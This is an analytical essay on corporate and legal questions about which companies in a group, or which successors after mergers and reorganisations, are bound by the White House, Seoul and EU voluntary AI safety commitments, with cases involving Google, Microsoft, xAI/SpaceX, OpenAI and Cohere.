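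The European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), cover fine proceedings in some detail but don't explain how to calculate turnover. They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a general limit of ten years.

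The procedure also requires the Commission to identify the provider exactly. The Commission must address its preliminary findings to a particular provider and give it at least 21 days to respond, and whoever responds must submit written proof of authority to act for that provider. A short name like "Google" wouldn't be enough, so a first case against a large group would probably show which of its companies the Commission regards as the provider.

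## Whether the White House and Seoul promises reach subsidiaries and sister companies

The White House and Seoul texts have no equivalent of the AI Act's "provider", so readers must infer from short names which companies in a group made the promises. Google's promise could be read narrowly, as binding only one of the companies Alphabet owns, or broadly, as binding the whole business people know as Google. The most defensible reading is probably that a signatory promised to keep the commitments in the businesses it controls, while its subsidiaries and sister companies made no promises of their own.

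### The narrow reading

The argument for the narrow reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each company in a group is a separate legal person.
2. A promise binds only the person who makes it.
3. The White House and Seoul texts name no subsidiaries or affiliates.
4. Therefore the promises don't bind subsidiaries or affiliates.

The first premise is true of companies but not of divisions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who should pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant, the US Supreme Court started from the general rule that a parent isn't liable for what its subsidiaries do. It added that people with jobs at both companies can "change hats" and act for one at a time. So although Sundar Pichai also has a position at Alphabet, what he signs for Google isn't automatically a promise by Alphabet.

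The second premise is also sound. The Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". The same is true of promises that aren't contracts. For example, a person can't commit a neighbour to keeping her dog quiet. The main exception is when the neighbour has given permission.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) refers to "companies", and the UK government's Seoul text refers to "organisations". Neither has a clause on subsidiaries. In a commercial contract, that omission would suggest that subsidiaries are excluded, because lawyers usually add "and its affiliates" when they want to include them. It is weaker evidence here, because the drafters left both words undefined and may never have considered the question.

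Some of the wording also makes little sense if each name means a single legal entity. Under the White House text, companies must treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property "for their business" and limit access to staff who need it. In many groups, one company owns the intellectual property and another employs the staff, and Florida alleges that OpenAI is organised roughly this way. If "OpenAI" meant only one of its companies, that company might need another's help to keep the promise.

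The Seoul text defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where the organisation "is headquartered". This is slight evidence that "organisation" means a whole business, because people normally use "headquarters" for a whole business, although a single company can have one too.

The narrow argument therefore shows only that someone else's promise doesn't bind a separate company. "Google" may still have referred to more than one company, or Google may have promised something about the companies it owns.

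### The broad reading

The broad reading also rests on three premises:

1. Governments and the public understood the group's brand name as the name of whoever was promising.
2. The parent controls its subsidiaries.
3. A parent that lets a subsidiary break the promise has broken it itself.

The first premise is convincing for businesses that use the brand. The White House text gives PaLM 2 as an example of the industry frontier, and few readers in 2023 would have asked which Google company trained it. The premise is weaker for subsidiaries with their own brands. Many people know that Microsoft owns LinkedIn, but they don't usually mean LinkedIn when they say "Microsoft".

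The second premise is true of subsidiaries by definition but false of sister companies. Google, for example, can't replace the board of Isomorphic Labs. Even a parent's control may be limited in practice if the subsidiary has outside investors, as Waymo does, because its directors may have to consider those investors' interests too.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what the parent promised. If an airline promises that all its planes carry life jackets, the promise is about its planes, so the airline breaks it when a regional subsidiary flies planes in the same livery without them. But a woman who promises to stop smoking is promising something about her own behaviour, so she doesn't break her promise when her adult son smokes, even if she pays his rent.

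Much of the two pledges' wording is closer to the airline's wording. In Seoul, organisations made promises about "their frontier AI models and systems", and the White House text covers AI-generated content from "any of their publicly available systems" within scope. In ordinary speech, a company's models include those of the businesses it owns, just as people call Instagram one of Meta's apps. The word "their" is the best textual support for the broad reading, but it could also mean only the models that the signatory develops itself.

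### Who would have broken the promise

A commitment that binds a subsidiary is different from a parent company's promise to make the subsidiary comply. Suppose GitHub, the software platform that Microsoft owns, released a frontier model without assessing its risks. The table shows three possible meanings of Microsoft's Seoul signature.

| What the signature means | Did Microsoft break a promise? | Did GitHub? |
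|---|---|---|
| Microsoft promised only about models that the signing company develops | No | No |
| Microsoft promised to make its subsidiaries comply | Yes | No |
| Microsoft promised on GitHub's behalf, with GitHub's permission | Only if it also promised to make GitHub comply | Yes |

The second meaning fits best. It uses "their models" in the ordinary sense, doesn't require GitHub to have agreed to anything, and holds Microsoft only to what it has the power to do. Microsoft couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that GitHub is a separate company, even though GitHub never made a pledge.

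Microsoft's lawyers could reasonably reply that one more sentence would have put this duty in the text, and nobody wrote it. The case for the second meaning is an inference from the wording and from Microsoft's control, so it is weaker when a parent has less control. If a parent owned 60% of a lab but the other shareholders could veto safety spending, the parent might have promised only to use its votes.

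What a parent must do about its subsidiary also depends on the type of commitment. Under the White House text, companies agreed to publish reports on significant new models in scope, so a parent would fail to meet this commitment if such a model went unreported, however hard the parent had tried. Companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information, so a parent that told its subsidiary to share information and followed up regularly would probably have done enough.

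### When the law joins related companies

Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between two companies. The pledges are almost certainly unenforceable as contracts, so the doctrines below would matter mainly in a lawsuit about something else, such as a misleading advertisement. They also show which facts about a corporate group a judge would consider important.

**Agency.** A company is another's agent if it agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control, and the other has shown that it wants this. Owning the agent's shares is neither necessary nor sufficient. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill* (1981), a grain elevator business had collapsed owing 86 farmers about $2 million. Cargill was its lender and main customer, not its parent. But Cargill had audited its books, pressed recommendations on its managers and required them to get Cargill's approval for major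 financial decisions. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the business had become Cargill's agent, so Cargill had to pay the farmers.

Under the law of agency, Google's signature would bind DeepMind if DeepMind had authorised Google to make promises for it, or approved the promise afterwards (ratification). If DeepMind trains models as Google's agent, Google could be responsible for what DeepMind does in that work, but DeepMind wouldn't be bound by Google's pledge. DeepMind's research for other group companies is consistent with agency but doesn't prove it, because a supplier can work for a customer without being its agent.

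Courts occasionally treat a company and its owner as one, which American lawyers call **piercing the corporate veil**. The American test varies by state, but courts usually ask whether the two were separate only on paper, for example because they mixed their money, and whether respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. English courts are stricter and generally require that someone deliberately used a company to evade an existing legal duty.

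In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), a well-known English case, Horne had promised his former employer that he wouldn't solicit its customers, then did so through a new company whose shares he didn't hold in his own name. The Court of Appeal ordered both Horne and the company to stop. A signatory that moved its best model into a new subsidiary to escape the Seoul commitments would be behaving much like Horne, but the Seoul promise, unlike his, isn't a binding contract. The comparison also doesn't work for LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, well before there was any pledge to evade.

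The FTC can hold several companies jointly responsible for deceptive conduct if they operated as a single business, known as a **common enterprise**. Courts consider whether the companies share owners, managers, offices, staff, money and advertising, and no single factor is decisive. In *FTC v. Network Services Depot* (2010), a federal appeals court found that related companies selling internet kiosks to investors were a common enterprise because they had pooled staff and funds, had the same owners and managers, and took part in the same venture.

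If the FTC brought a deception case against Google over its safety claims, it could try to add the lab as part of a common enterprise. The shared brand and workforce would help the FTC's case. Google would reply that large listed groups keep proper accounts for each company, unlike many of the small businesses that lose these cases. Even if the FTC won, the lab would be liable for the deception but would not be bound by the commitments in future.

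### Four test cases

In each case, we assume the business finishes a general-purpose model powerful enough to fall within the relevant text's scope. "Covered" in the table means that at least one signatory has made a promise about the model.

| Business | Link to a signatory | Narrow reading | Broad reading | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team in Amazon's cloud business, AWS | Division of Amazon, if it has no separate company | Covered | Covered | Covered |
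| LinkedIn or GitHub | Subsidiary of Microsoft | Not covered | Covered | Covered by Microsoft's promise |
| Isomorphic Labs or Waymo | Sister company of Google | Not covered | Covered only if "Google" means Alphabet | Not covered |
| Tesla | Shares Elon Musk with xAI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

AWS is a division of Amazon, so its models are Amazon's and both readings cover them. The White House text also names Amazon's Titan models, which AWS sells, as an example of the frontier, so it would be odd if the promise excluded AWS.

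Amazon Web Services, Inc. (AWS) is a separate company owned by Amazon.com, Inc. A team with no company of its own belongs to whichever company employs it, which could be either of these. If only the parent signed and AWS employs the team, the narrow reading would exclude the team's models. But Adam Selipsky, who ran AWS, represented Amazon at the White House, so AWS is more likely than most subsidiaries to have made the promise itself.

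Microsoft owned LinkedIn and GitHub before any of the commitments existed, so they don't raise the question of whether a signature covers companies acquired later. There is no public evidence that either authorised Microsoft to make promises on its behalf. But Microsoft can stop them from releasing a model, so it can fairly count their models as its own. If GitHub released a model without the promised safeguards, critics should complain to Microsoft.

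Google doesn't control Isomorphic Labs or Waymo, so it can't have promised to make them comply, as Microsoft could for GitHub. Alphabet controls both, but it isn't named on the White House or Seoul list. The best argument for coverage is that "Google" was shorthand for the whole group, since Kent Walker, who represented it at the White House, worked for both Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. However, under the "changing hats" rule in *Bestfoods*, people who hold positions at two companies can represent each separately, so shared managers aren't enough to make two companies one.

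The question of whether the promises reach subsidiaries and sister companies may not come up often. A model that only drives cars or designs drugs isn't general-purpose, so the Seoul commitments wouldn't cover it even if Google had trained it. If Isomorphic Labs used Gemini, Google's promises about Gemini would still apply because Gemini is Google's own model.

xAI accepted the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so only the Seoul commitments could cover Tesla. Musk runs Tesla and has great influence over it, but it is a listed company with its own board and many other shareholders. Neither xAI nor its parent, SpaceX, can give Tesla orders. If a shared owner were enough, xAI's signature would also cover Musk's Boring Company and Neuralink, and nobody seems to have suggested that it does.

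xAI's promise can still affect Tesla's cars, though Tesla itself has promised nothing. Tesla has put xAI's Grok chatbot in its cars, and the UK government's text requires risk assessments to consider the context in which a model is deployed. If the version of Grok in the cars is a frontier model, xAI should consider that use in its risk assessments.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

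The safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul offer limited evidence of how they understood their promises. A company that meant to promise only for one legal entity might have said so in its framework. But a company can apply its rules more widely than it promised to, and companies wrote recent versions partly in response to new laws.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, publishes the company's frontier safety framework. The newest version listed on the lab's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026. The glossary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", internal deployments as releases "restricted to Google employees", and external deployments as releases "to entities outside of Google". The lab therefore appears to consider itself part of Google. Google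 (2026) also calls the framework "our latest Frontier Safety Framework" in its report on responsible AI.

The same definitions suggest that Alphabet's other businesses are outside parties. Alphabet's annual report puts Isomorphic Labs outside Google, so giving it an unreleased Gemini model would probably count as an external deployment. Google DeepMind would normally have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities first, although it can skip this for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. That fits the answer in the third test case. The definition of internal deployment is harder to apply, because some of the Alphabet companies that employ DeepMind's workforce might not be part of Google.

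Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states its origins most clearly, tracing them to the Seoul commitments. It "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". "First party" normally distinguishes a company's own models from those it gets from others, such as OpenAI, so the term doesn't settle whether GitHub's models are included.

A more useful passage is probably the one saying that Microsoft checks for early signs of dangerous capabilities in "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". It lists California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act as examples. If GitHub trained a model that one of those laws covered, this wording would be broad enough to include it, whether or not "Microsoft" includes GitHub elsewhere.

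GitHub might be more likely to fine-tune someone else's model. Microsoft runs the same check when its fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If it doesn't know the original compute of an outside frontier model, it uses a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead. The European Commission uses the same two thresholds. A GitHub project that used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune a frontier model whose original compute was unknown would be over the threshold, but only if GitHub's fine-tuning counts as Microsoft's.

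Microsoft's wider rules suggest that its promises cover its subsidiaries. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes requirements that apply consistently across "the models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy". It also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. But "we" could exclude a subsidiary that runs its own review process.

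Amazon ties its framework to its "endorsement" of the Seoul commitments and applies it to "frontier models developed by Amazon". The framework is part of an "Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program", and Amazon's senior leaders review the safeguards for any model that crosses a danger threshold. AWS appears mainly as the secure infrastructure on which Amazon trains models. These passages don't identify a legal entity, but the company-wide programme suggests that the promise covers more than the parent company.

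Amazon also seems to apply the framework to models below its flagship. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier report on Amazon's Premier model. The researchers work for a group called Amazon Nova Responsible AI, whose name shows which models they work on but not which Amazon company employs them.

An earlier version of Meta's framework linked its scope directly to the Seoul commitments, "which Meta signed in May 2024". The scope section of the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, no longer mentions the commitments. It defines frontier AI as certain highly capable general-purpose models "that we are developing for deployment". Meta says its product teams use AI across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and it requires a risk review for new launches "across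 the company". This suggests that Meta thinks of the business as a whole, though the passage is mostly about products that use its models, not subsidiaries that might train their own.

The Seoul list names Naver and G42, but their best-known models are developed by subsidiaries, Naver Cloud and Inception. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists "Naver's AI Safety Framework" and "G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework", so the frameworks also carry the parent companies' names. If Naver's framework didn't cover Naver Cloud, it would miss the HyperCLOVA X models, the group's most obvious candidates for coverage. A title is only modest evidence of what a framework covers, but in these two cases, applying the promise only to the named company would leave it covering very little.

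METR's list of 12 developers doesn't include separate frameworks from LinkedIn, GitHub, Isomorphic Labs, Waymo or Tesla. These companies may rely on a related company's framework or may not develop frontier models, so their absence isn't evidence for or against the promises covering them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports on safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. According to TIME, a Google product head said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. By then, Google had made the model available to all its free users.

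TIME reports that Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't identify them.

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses "Google DeepMind" of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, then lists what "Google explicitly committed to". PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, also names Google in its title. The campaigners evidently assumed that Google's promise also bound the lab.

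Google DeepMind didn't dispute this. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported the company's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute received the model only after its release.

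Google may not have broken the Seoul commitments as clearly as the letter suggests. Organisations promised to assess risks before deployment, but to use outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so government testing after the release doesn't prove a breach. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Paragraph VIII requires organisations to explain how outsiders, including governments, are involved in assessing risks, and Google took months to name the testers. The text sets no deadline, but a safety report is much less useful when it comes out a month after people start using the model.

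The White House promise to report on significant new models probably also applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was very likely more powerful than the 2023 models named in the July wording. Google also claimed that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins", so it would be hard to argue that it was below the frontier, even if the frontier moves.

Google DeepMind's reply is good evidence that it accepts the Seoul commitments as its own. If Google had signed without the lab's authority, a court might treat a statement like this as ratification, although a press spokesperson may lack the authority to ratify it. The reply is weaker evidence about other subsidiaries, because the UK government's press release had named Google DeepMind beside Google and quoted the lab's general counsel.

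Gemini 2.5 Pro could count as covered even under the narrow reading, because Google itself released the model to the public. A model that LinkedIn or GitHub trained and released under its own brand would be a much better test, but no public dispute seems to have involved one yet.

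## What happens when a signatory is bought, merges or reorganises

Since signing, xAI has become part of SpaceX, most of Inflection's staff have left for Microsoft, and OpenAI has a new main company. None of the three texts has a clause on sales, mergers or successors. The UK government last revised its Seoul list in February 2025, before most of these changes.

The form of a deal usually determines what happens to a company's legal duties. It is a less reliable guide to what happens to the White House and Seoul commitments, which were almost certainly never legally binding.

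### Four ways to take over a lab

Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model, accepted the Seoul commitments and borrowed $10 million from a bank. A larger company wants the model and the people who built it.

The buyer could buy the start-up's shares. The start-up would then be the same legal entity with a new owner, and it would still owe the bank. Or the start-up could merge into the buyer and disappear. Under American state law, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of the one that disappears, so the bank could collect from the buyer.

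In an asset purchase, the buyer would take the model and the computers, and normally only the debts it agreed to take. The start-up would still exist, with the money from the sale but no model. The buyer could instead license the model and hire the staff. The start-up would then keep its model and its debts but have few people left to handle either.

| Deal | Who owes the bank | Who has made the Seoul promise |
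|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Start-up | Start-up |
| Merger into the buyer | Buyer | Buyer, on the most sensible reading |
| Asset purchase | Start-up, with exceptions | Start-up, unless the buyer adopts the promise |
| Licence and hire | Start-up | Start-up |

American courts make exceptions to the rule that a company buying another's assets doesn't take on its debts. The buyer can inherit them if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is just the seller under another name, or if the aim was to escape creditors. California goes further when a product injures someone. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after the company that made it had sold its factory, name and goodwill. The California Supreme Court let him claim against the buyer, which had kept making the same ladders under the same name. A company that buys a model and keeps selling it under the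 old brand might face a similar argument, though the ruling concerned compensation for injuries rather than the seller's promises.

The Seoul promise isn't a debt, so no merger statute clearly passes it to the buyer, but it would be odd for a merger to end it. Suppose a supermarket chain promises to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and a rival then buys it. Shoppers will expect the shops to keep the promise until the new owner announces otherwise, and few will ask whether the deal was a share purchase or a merger. After a deal, a pledge survives mostly as this kind of public expectation. The expectation attaches to the business and its brand more than to a legal entity, so it is strongest when both continue and weakest when only the staff or the technology move.

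The buyer can also take on the start-up's safety pledge by repeating it. If the buyer leaves the pledge on a website it now runs, it is making its own claim to customers, and the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive if it's false.

The EU Code is different because the duties behind it are legal. After a merger, the surviving company would almost certainly have to comply with the AI Act for the models it acquired. It is less clear whether the company would also inherit the signature. The European Commission's guidance on signing doesn't mention mergers. A signatory can withdraw at any time, so a signature looks more like a statement of how a company plans to comply than an obligation that passes to a successor. A non-signatory that absorbed a signatory could remove the doubt by submitting its own signature form.

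The Act is harder to apply to an asset purchase. A company that buys a model already on sale in the EU doesn't fit the definition of a provider, because it didn't develop the model or introduce it to the EU market. The AI Office would probably still hold the buyer responsible for any new version it released, but the seller might remain the provider of the old one.

### xAI and its new parent

xAI has changed owner once and name twice since it accepted the Seoul commitments.

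| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI accepts the Seoul commitments |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, Musk's social media company |
| By August 2025 | xAI signs one chapter of the EU Code |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| July 2026 | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
| October 2026 | SpaceXAI becomes SpaceXSI |

Fortune reports that xAI bought X for $33 billion, all in shares. The deal didn't obviously affect xAI's commitments, because xAI was the buyer and X was a social network with no well-known frontier model.

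The sale to SpaceX was carried out by merger but had the effect of a share purchase. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) provided for two mergers on the same day. First, a SpaceX shell company merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which became SpaceX's wholly owned subsidiary. X.AI Holdings Corp. then merged into a second SpaceX shell, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The parties intended the two mergers together to count as a reorganisation under US tax law, which is probably why they needed both.

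Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026) describes SpaceX as having "formally absorbed" X.AI Holdings Corp. on 2 February 2026. SpaceX did absorb the business, but the corporation merged into a SpaceX subsidiary, X.AI Holdings LLC, so its legal duties passed to that subsidiary rather than to SpaceX.

The holding company, which the merger agreement calls "xAI" for short, may not be the original signatory. It seems to date from the X deal, ten months after the Seoul summit, so an operating company beneath it probably made the Seoul commitment. If so, the February mergers changed only who owned the signatory.

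In May 2026 Musk announced on X that he planned to dissolve xAI, leaving only "the AI products from SpaceX", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). This could mean that xAI would merge into SpaceX, which would then take on its legal duties, or that SpaceX would take the staff and models and close the company, leaving nobody responsible for xAI's commitment. Musk may also only have meant that the business would lose its separate management and brand. In July, xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI, which Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) connects with his announcement.

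A separate company still existed five months after his post. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 October, individual users of the Grok chatbot contract with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company, whereas SpaceX is a Texas corporation. SpaceXAI LLC could be xAI's old operating company with a new name, in which case its promises are unaffected, or a different company that took over the business. Nevada's company records should show which.

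None of this makes SpaceX a signatory. A subsidiary's promise doesn't bind its parent, and under the argument from parental control, a company is responsible only for the businesses it controls. xAI's signatures are evidence only about the models its own business develops.

That could matter if Musk's description of Grok as a SpaceX product became literally true. If SpaceX employed the researchers directly and trained the next Grok itself, the Seoul promise would stay with the old company, which would have no new models for it to cover. Critics could fairly accuse SpaceX of dropping the promise, since the product and the people would be the same, but SpaceX could answer that it had never made one. Under the EU Code, SpaceX would need to sign as the new model's provider to get the benefits of the safety chapter.

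The name changes create a smaller problem, because lists of signatories can go out of date. The European Commission still listed "xAI" on 9 September 2026, two months after the company became SpaceXAI. In October the company changed its name again, to SpaceXSI, as Euronews' *Musk to follow Trump and rebrand SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI* (2026) had reported it would. Someone who searched that list for "SpaceXSI" would wrongly conclude that the developer of Grok had never signed.

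### Inflection's staff and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's co-founder and chief executive, represented the company at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 he moved to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business, and co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff went with him. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Microsoft didn't buy Inflection, which continued under a new chief executive and focused on business customers.

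Inflection's White House commitment stayed with Inflection when Suleyman moved to Microsoft, because he had made it on the company's behalf. The people who would have tested Inflection's next model also moved to Microsoft, but that didn't transfer the commitment either.

This made little practical difference because Microsoft had accepted the same White House commitments on the same day. Whatever the former Inflection staff build at Microsoft is a Microsoft model and falls under Microsoft's commitments. If they had gone to Apple instead, they would have worked for four months at a company without those commitments, because Apple didn't accept them until July 2024.

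In May 2024, Inflection accepted the Seoul commitments, which included publishing rules for frontier models. Two months earlier, it had lost most of its staff, including most of the people who might have built such a model. The remaining company evidently thought it could still make its own commitments, and the UK government agreed. A reader who sees "Inflection AI" on both lists could easily assume that the same team made both commitments.

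Regulators can treat a deal as a merger even when no company is bought, if their law allows it. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection and its licensing deal together amounted to a merger under British competition law, because a team with its know-how can be a business even without the company that employed it. The authority cleared the deal and didn't require Microsoft to keep any of Inflection's promises, but its reasoning would also suit voluntary commitments. If a buyer has taken over nearly everything a lab needed to keep its commitments, there is a good case for asking the buyer to make the same ones.

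### Which company now stands behind "OpenAI"

OpenAI accepted the White House and Seoul commitments and signed the EU Code before it completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Until then, the non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation controlled several for-profit companies, and there was a cap on what investors could earn. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no such cap, in OpenAI Group PBC, the main for-profit company.

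The Foundation initially held about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation is still the parent because it appoints the company's directors. A test based only on share ownership would not identify it as the parent, and would rank Microsoft slightly higher.

Who stands behind the old promises depends on which company "OpenAI" meant when it made them:

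- If it meant the non-profit, the promises belong to the Foundation, which is the same legal entity under another name. As it controls OpenAI Group, it can fairly be asked to make the group comply.
- If it meant one of the operating companies, the promises are probably still there. Florida alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Global and OpenAI Holdings all still exist and have roles in the business.
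- If it meant the whole business, the promises now cover OpenAI Group and the companies below it.

ChatGPT's models are still covered on the first and third of these readings. They are probably covered on the second too, provided the company that made the promise still develops the models or controls the company that does. The recapitalisation therefore doesn't seem to have released any model from OpenAI's promises, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have disowned them. But it did make it harder to say which company would be responsible if a promise were broken, because OpenAI Group may never have accepted the 2023 and 2024 commitments in its own name.

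The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they allowed the recapitalisation. Under Delaware's conditions, a safety committee of the Foundation oversees model development and release at OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, and can stop a release. These conditions don't continue the White House commitments, but they show that officials can use a reorganisation to ask which companies a safety arrangement covers, and that OpenAI was willing to answer.

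For the EU Code, the effect of the recapitalisation depends on whether it changed the provider of OpenAI's models. If the same operating company still offers them in Europe, its signature continues without further action. If OpenAI Group took over that role, it should have submitted its own form. The public list wouldn't show the difference, because both companies would presumably appear as "OpenAI".

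### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data for other developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues to lead its work on advanced AI, but kept his seat on Scale's board.

Meta and Scale had both accepted the White House commitments, and each remained responsible for its own promise after their deal. The deal didn't give Meta the power to make Scale comply, so the argument from parental control doesn't apply. It also didn't extend Meta's Seoul commitments to Scale, which never accepted them. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI, according to Fortune. The investment gave Tesla preferred stock in a signatory but didn't commit Tesla to xAI's promises.

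A full takeover of Scale by Meta would be more complicated because the two companies accepted different wordings. Meta's version covers models more powerful than the industry frontier, while Scale's covers models more powerful than its own previous best. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 100 and Scale's best scores 60, and that both thresholds rise as models improve. If Scale trained a model that scored 70 as a Meta subsidiary, Scale's promise would cover it but Meta's would not. Both promises would cover a model that scored 105.

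After such a takeover, Scale's promise is better read as continuing for as long as Scale does, because a change of owner isn't a withdrawal. People might reasonably assume that the parent's promise had replaced Scale's. In this example, that would drop the model scoring 70 from coverage.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, which accepted all three sets of commitments, is combining with Aleph Alpha, which signed only the EU Code. The two companies announced the plan on 24 April 2026, and Cohere (2026) announced on 16 September that they had signed an agreement. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it later that year.

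The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). The companies call it a merger, but someone familiar with the deal told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger of the two, was buying Aleph Alpha. Neither description settles the final legal structure.

| Final structure | EU Code | White House and Seoul commitments |
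|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha becomes Cohere's subsidiary | Each signature covers that company's own models | Cohere's promises probably extend to Aleph Alpha's models |
| Aleph Alpha merges into Cohere | Cohere's signature is enough | Cohere's promises cover all the models |
| A new parent owns both | Each signature covers that company's own models | The new parent has promised nothing, and Cohere's promises stay with the old Cohere |

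The last structure would be the most confusing if the new parent took the name Cohere. The parent would appear to be on all three lists without having accepted any commitments, and Aleph Alpha would be a sister company of the actual signatory, outside its control. Nothing in the announcements suggests that the companies intend this. Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to become Cohere's chief research officer, which points to a single research organisation whose models would all be Cohere's.

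The EU signatures are the simplest part, because both companies signed and the Act ties each signature to the provider. The European Commission listed the companies separately on 9 September, a week before they signed their merger agreement. If Aleph Alpha's name later disappears from that list, the reason will probably be the merger rather than a decision to leave the Code.

Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory's home government depends on where the company has its headquarters. The new Cohere will have headquarters in both Canada and Germany, so both governments could claim to be the one it should consult about its risk thresholds. The German government has also taken a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro and secured special rights, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a dpa news agency report. Those rights come from the investment rather than any safety pledge, but they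 give Germany another reason to expect Cohere to consult it.

The companies' April announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (Schwarz Digits, 2026), lists privacy, security and "responsible innovation" as shared values. It doesn't mention any of the three sets of commitments.

### When a signatory buys a company that hasn't signed

No government or signatory appears to have stated publicly whether a commitment extends to a business that the signatory buys later. The European Commission's guidance on signing doesn't discuss newly acquired companies, nor do the White House and Seoul texts. The new business could be covered immediately, only after the buyer integrates it, or never.

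The case for immediate coverage is that the buyer controls the new subsidiary from the day the deal closes. If a signatory's promise about "their" models covers its subsidiaries' models, it should also cover those of a subsidiary acquired yesterday. People usually read continuing promises this way. For example, an airline that promised life jackets on all its planes couldn't exempt the ones it bought last month.

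A buyer may be unable to carry out some of the promises straight away. In Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before and during training and before release, but a subsidiary may have passed those stages before the deal. That is a good reason not to blame the buyer for what happened earlier, but it doesn't justify ignoring the promise afterwards. Suppose that on 1 March a signatory buys a start-up with three frontier models at different stages.

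| Model's stage on 1 March | What the buyer can still do under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| Already on sale | Assess the risks now, and withdraw the model if they are intolerable |
| Half trained | Assess the risks during the rest of training and before release |
| Planned | Everything |

The new subsidiary might need some leeway even for the planned model, because it first has to learn the buyer's safety framework and perhaps improve its security. When the EU Code was new, the Commission treated signatories that needed time to implement it as acting in good faith. A few months of the same tolerance would be reasonable after a purchase.

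Waiting for integration is more convenient for the buyer, but integration has no exact date. It might happen when the subsidiary adopts the parent's brand, moves its staff onto the parent's payroll or starts using the parent's computers. A buyer could put off all three indefinitely. LinkedIn, for example, has kept its own name for a decade under Microsoft.

Building an acquired company's technology into a signatory's product can still settle whether the signatory's commitments apply. Cohere agreed in 2026 to buy Reliant AI and plans to build Reliant's technology into North for Pharma, its own product for pharmaceutical companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A specialised tool for drug research probably isn't frontier AI under the Seoul definition, so Reliant's work may have been outside the commitments whoever owned it. But once the technology is part of a Cohere product that runs on a Cohere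 model, Cohere's Seoul promises about that model cover its behaviour in the product.

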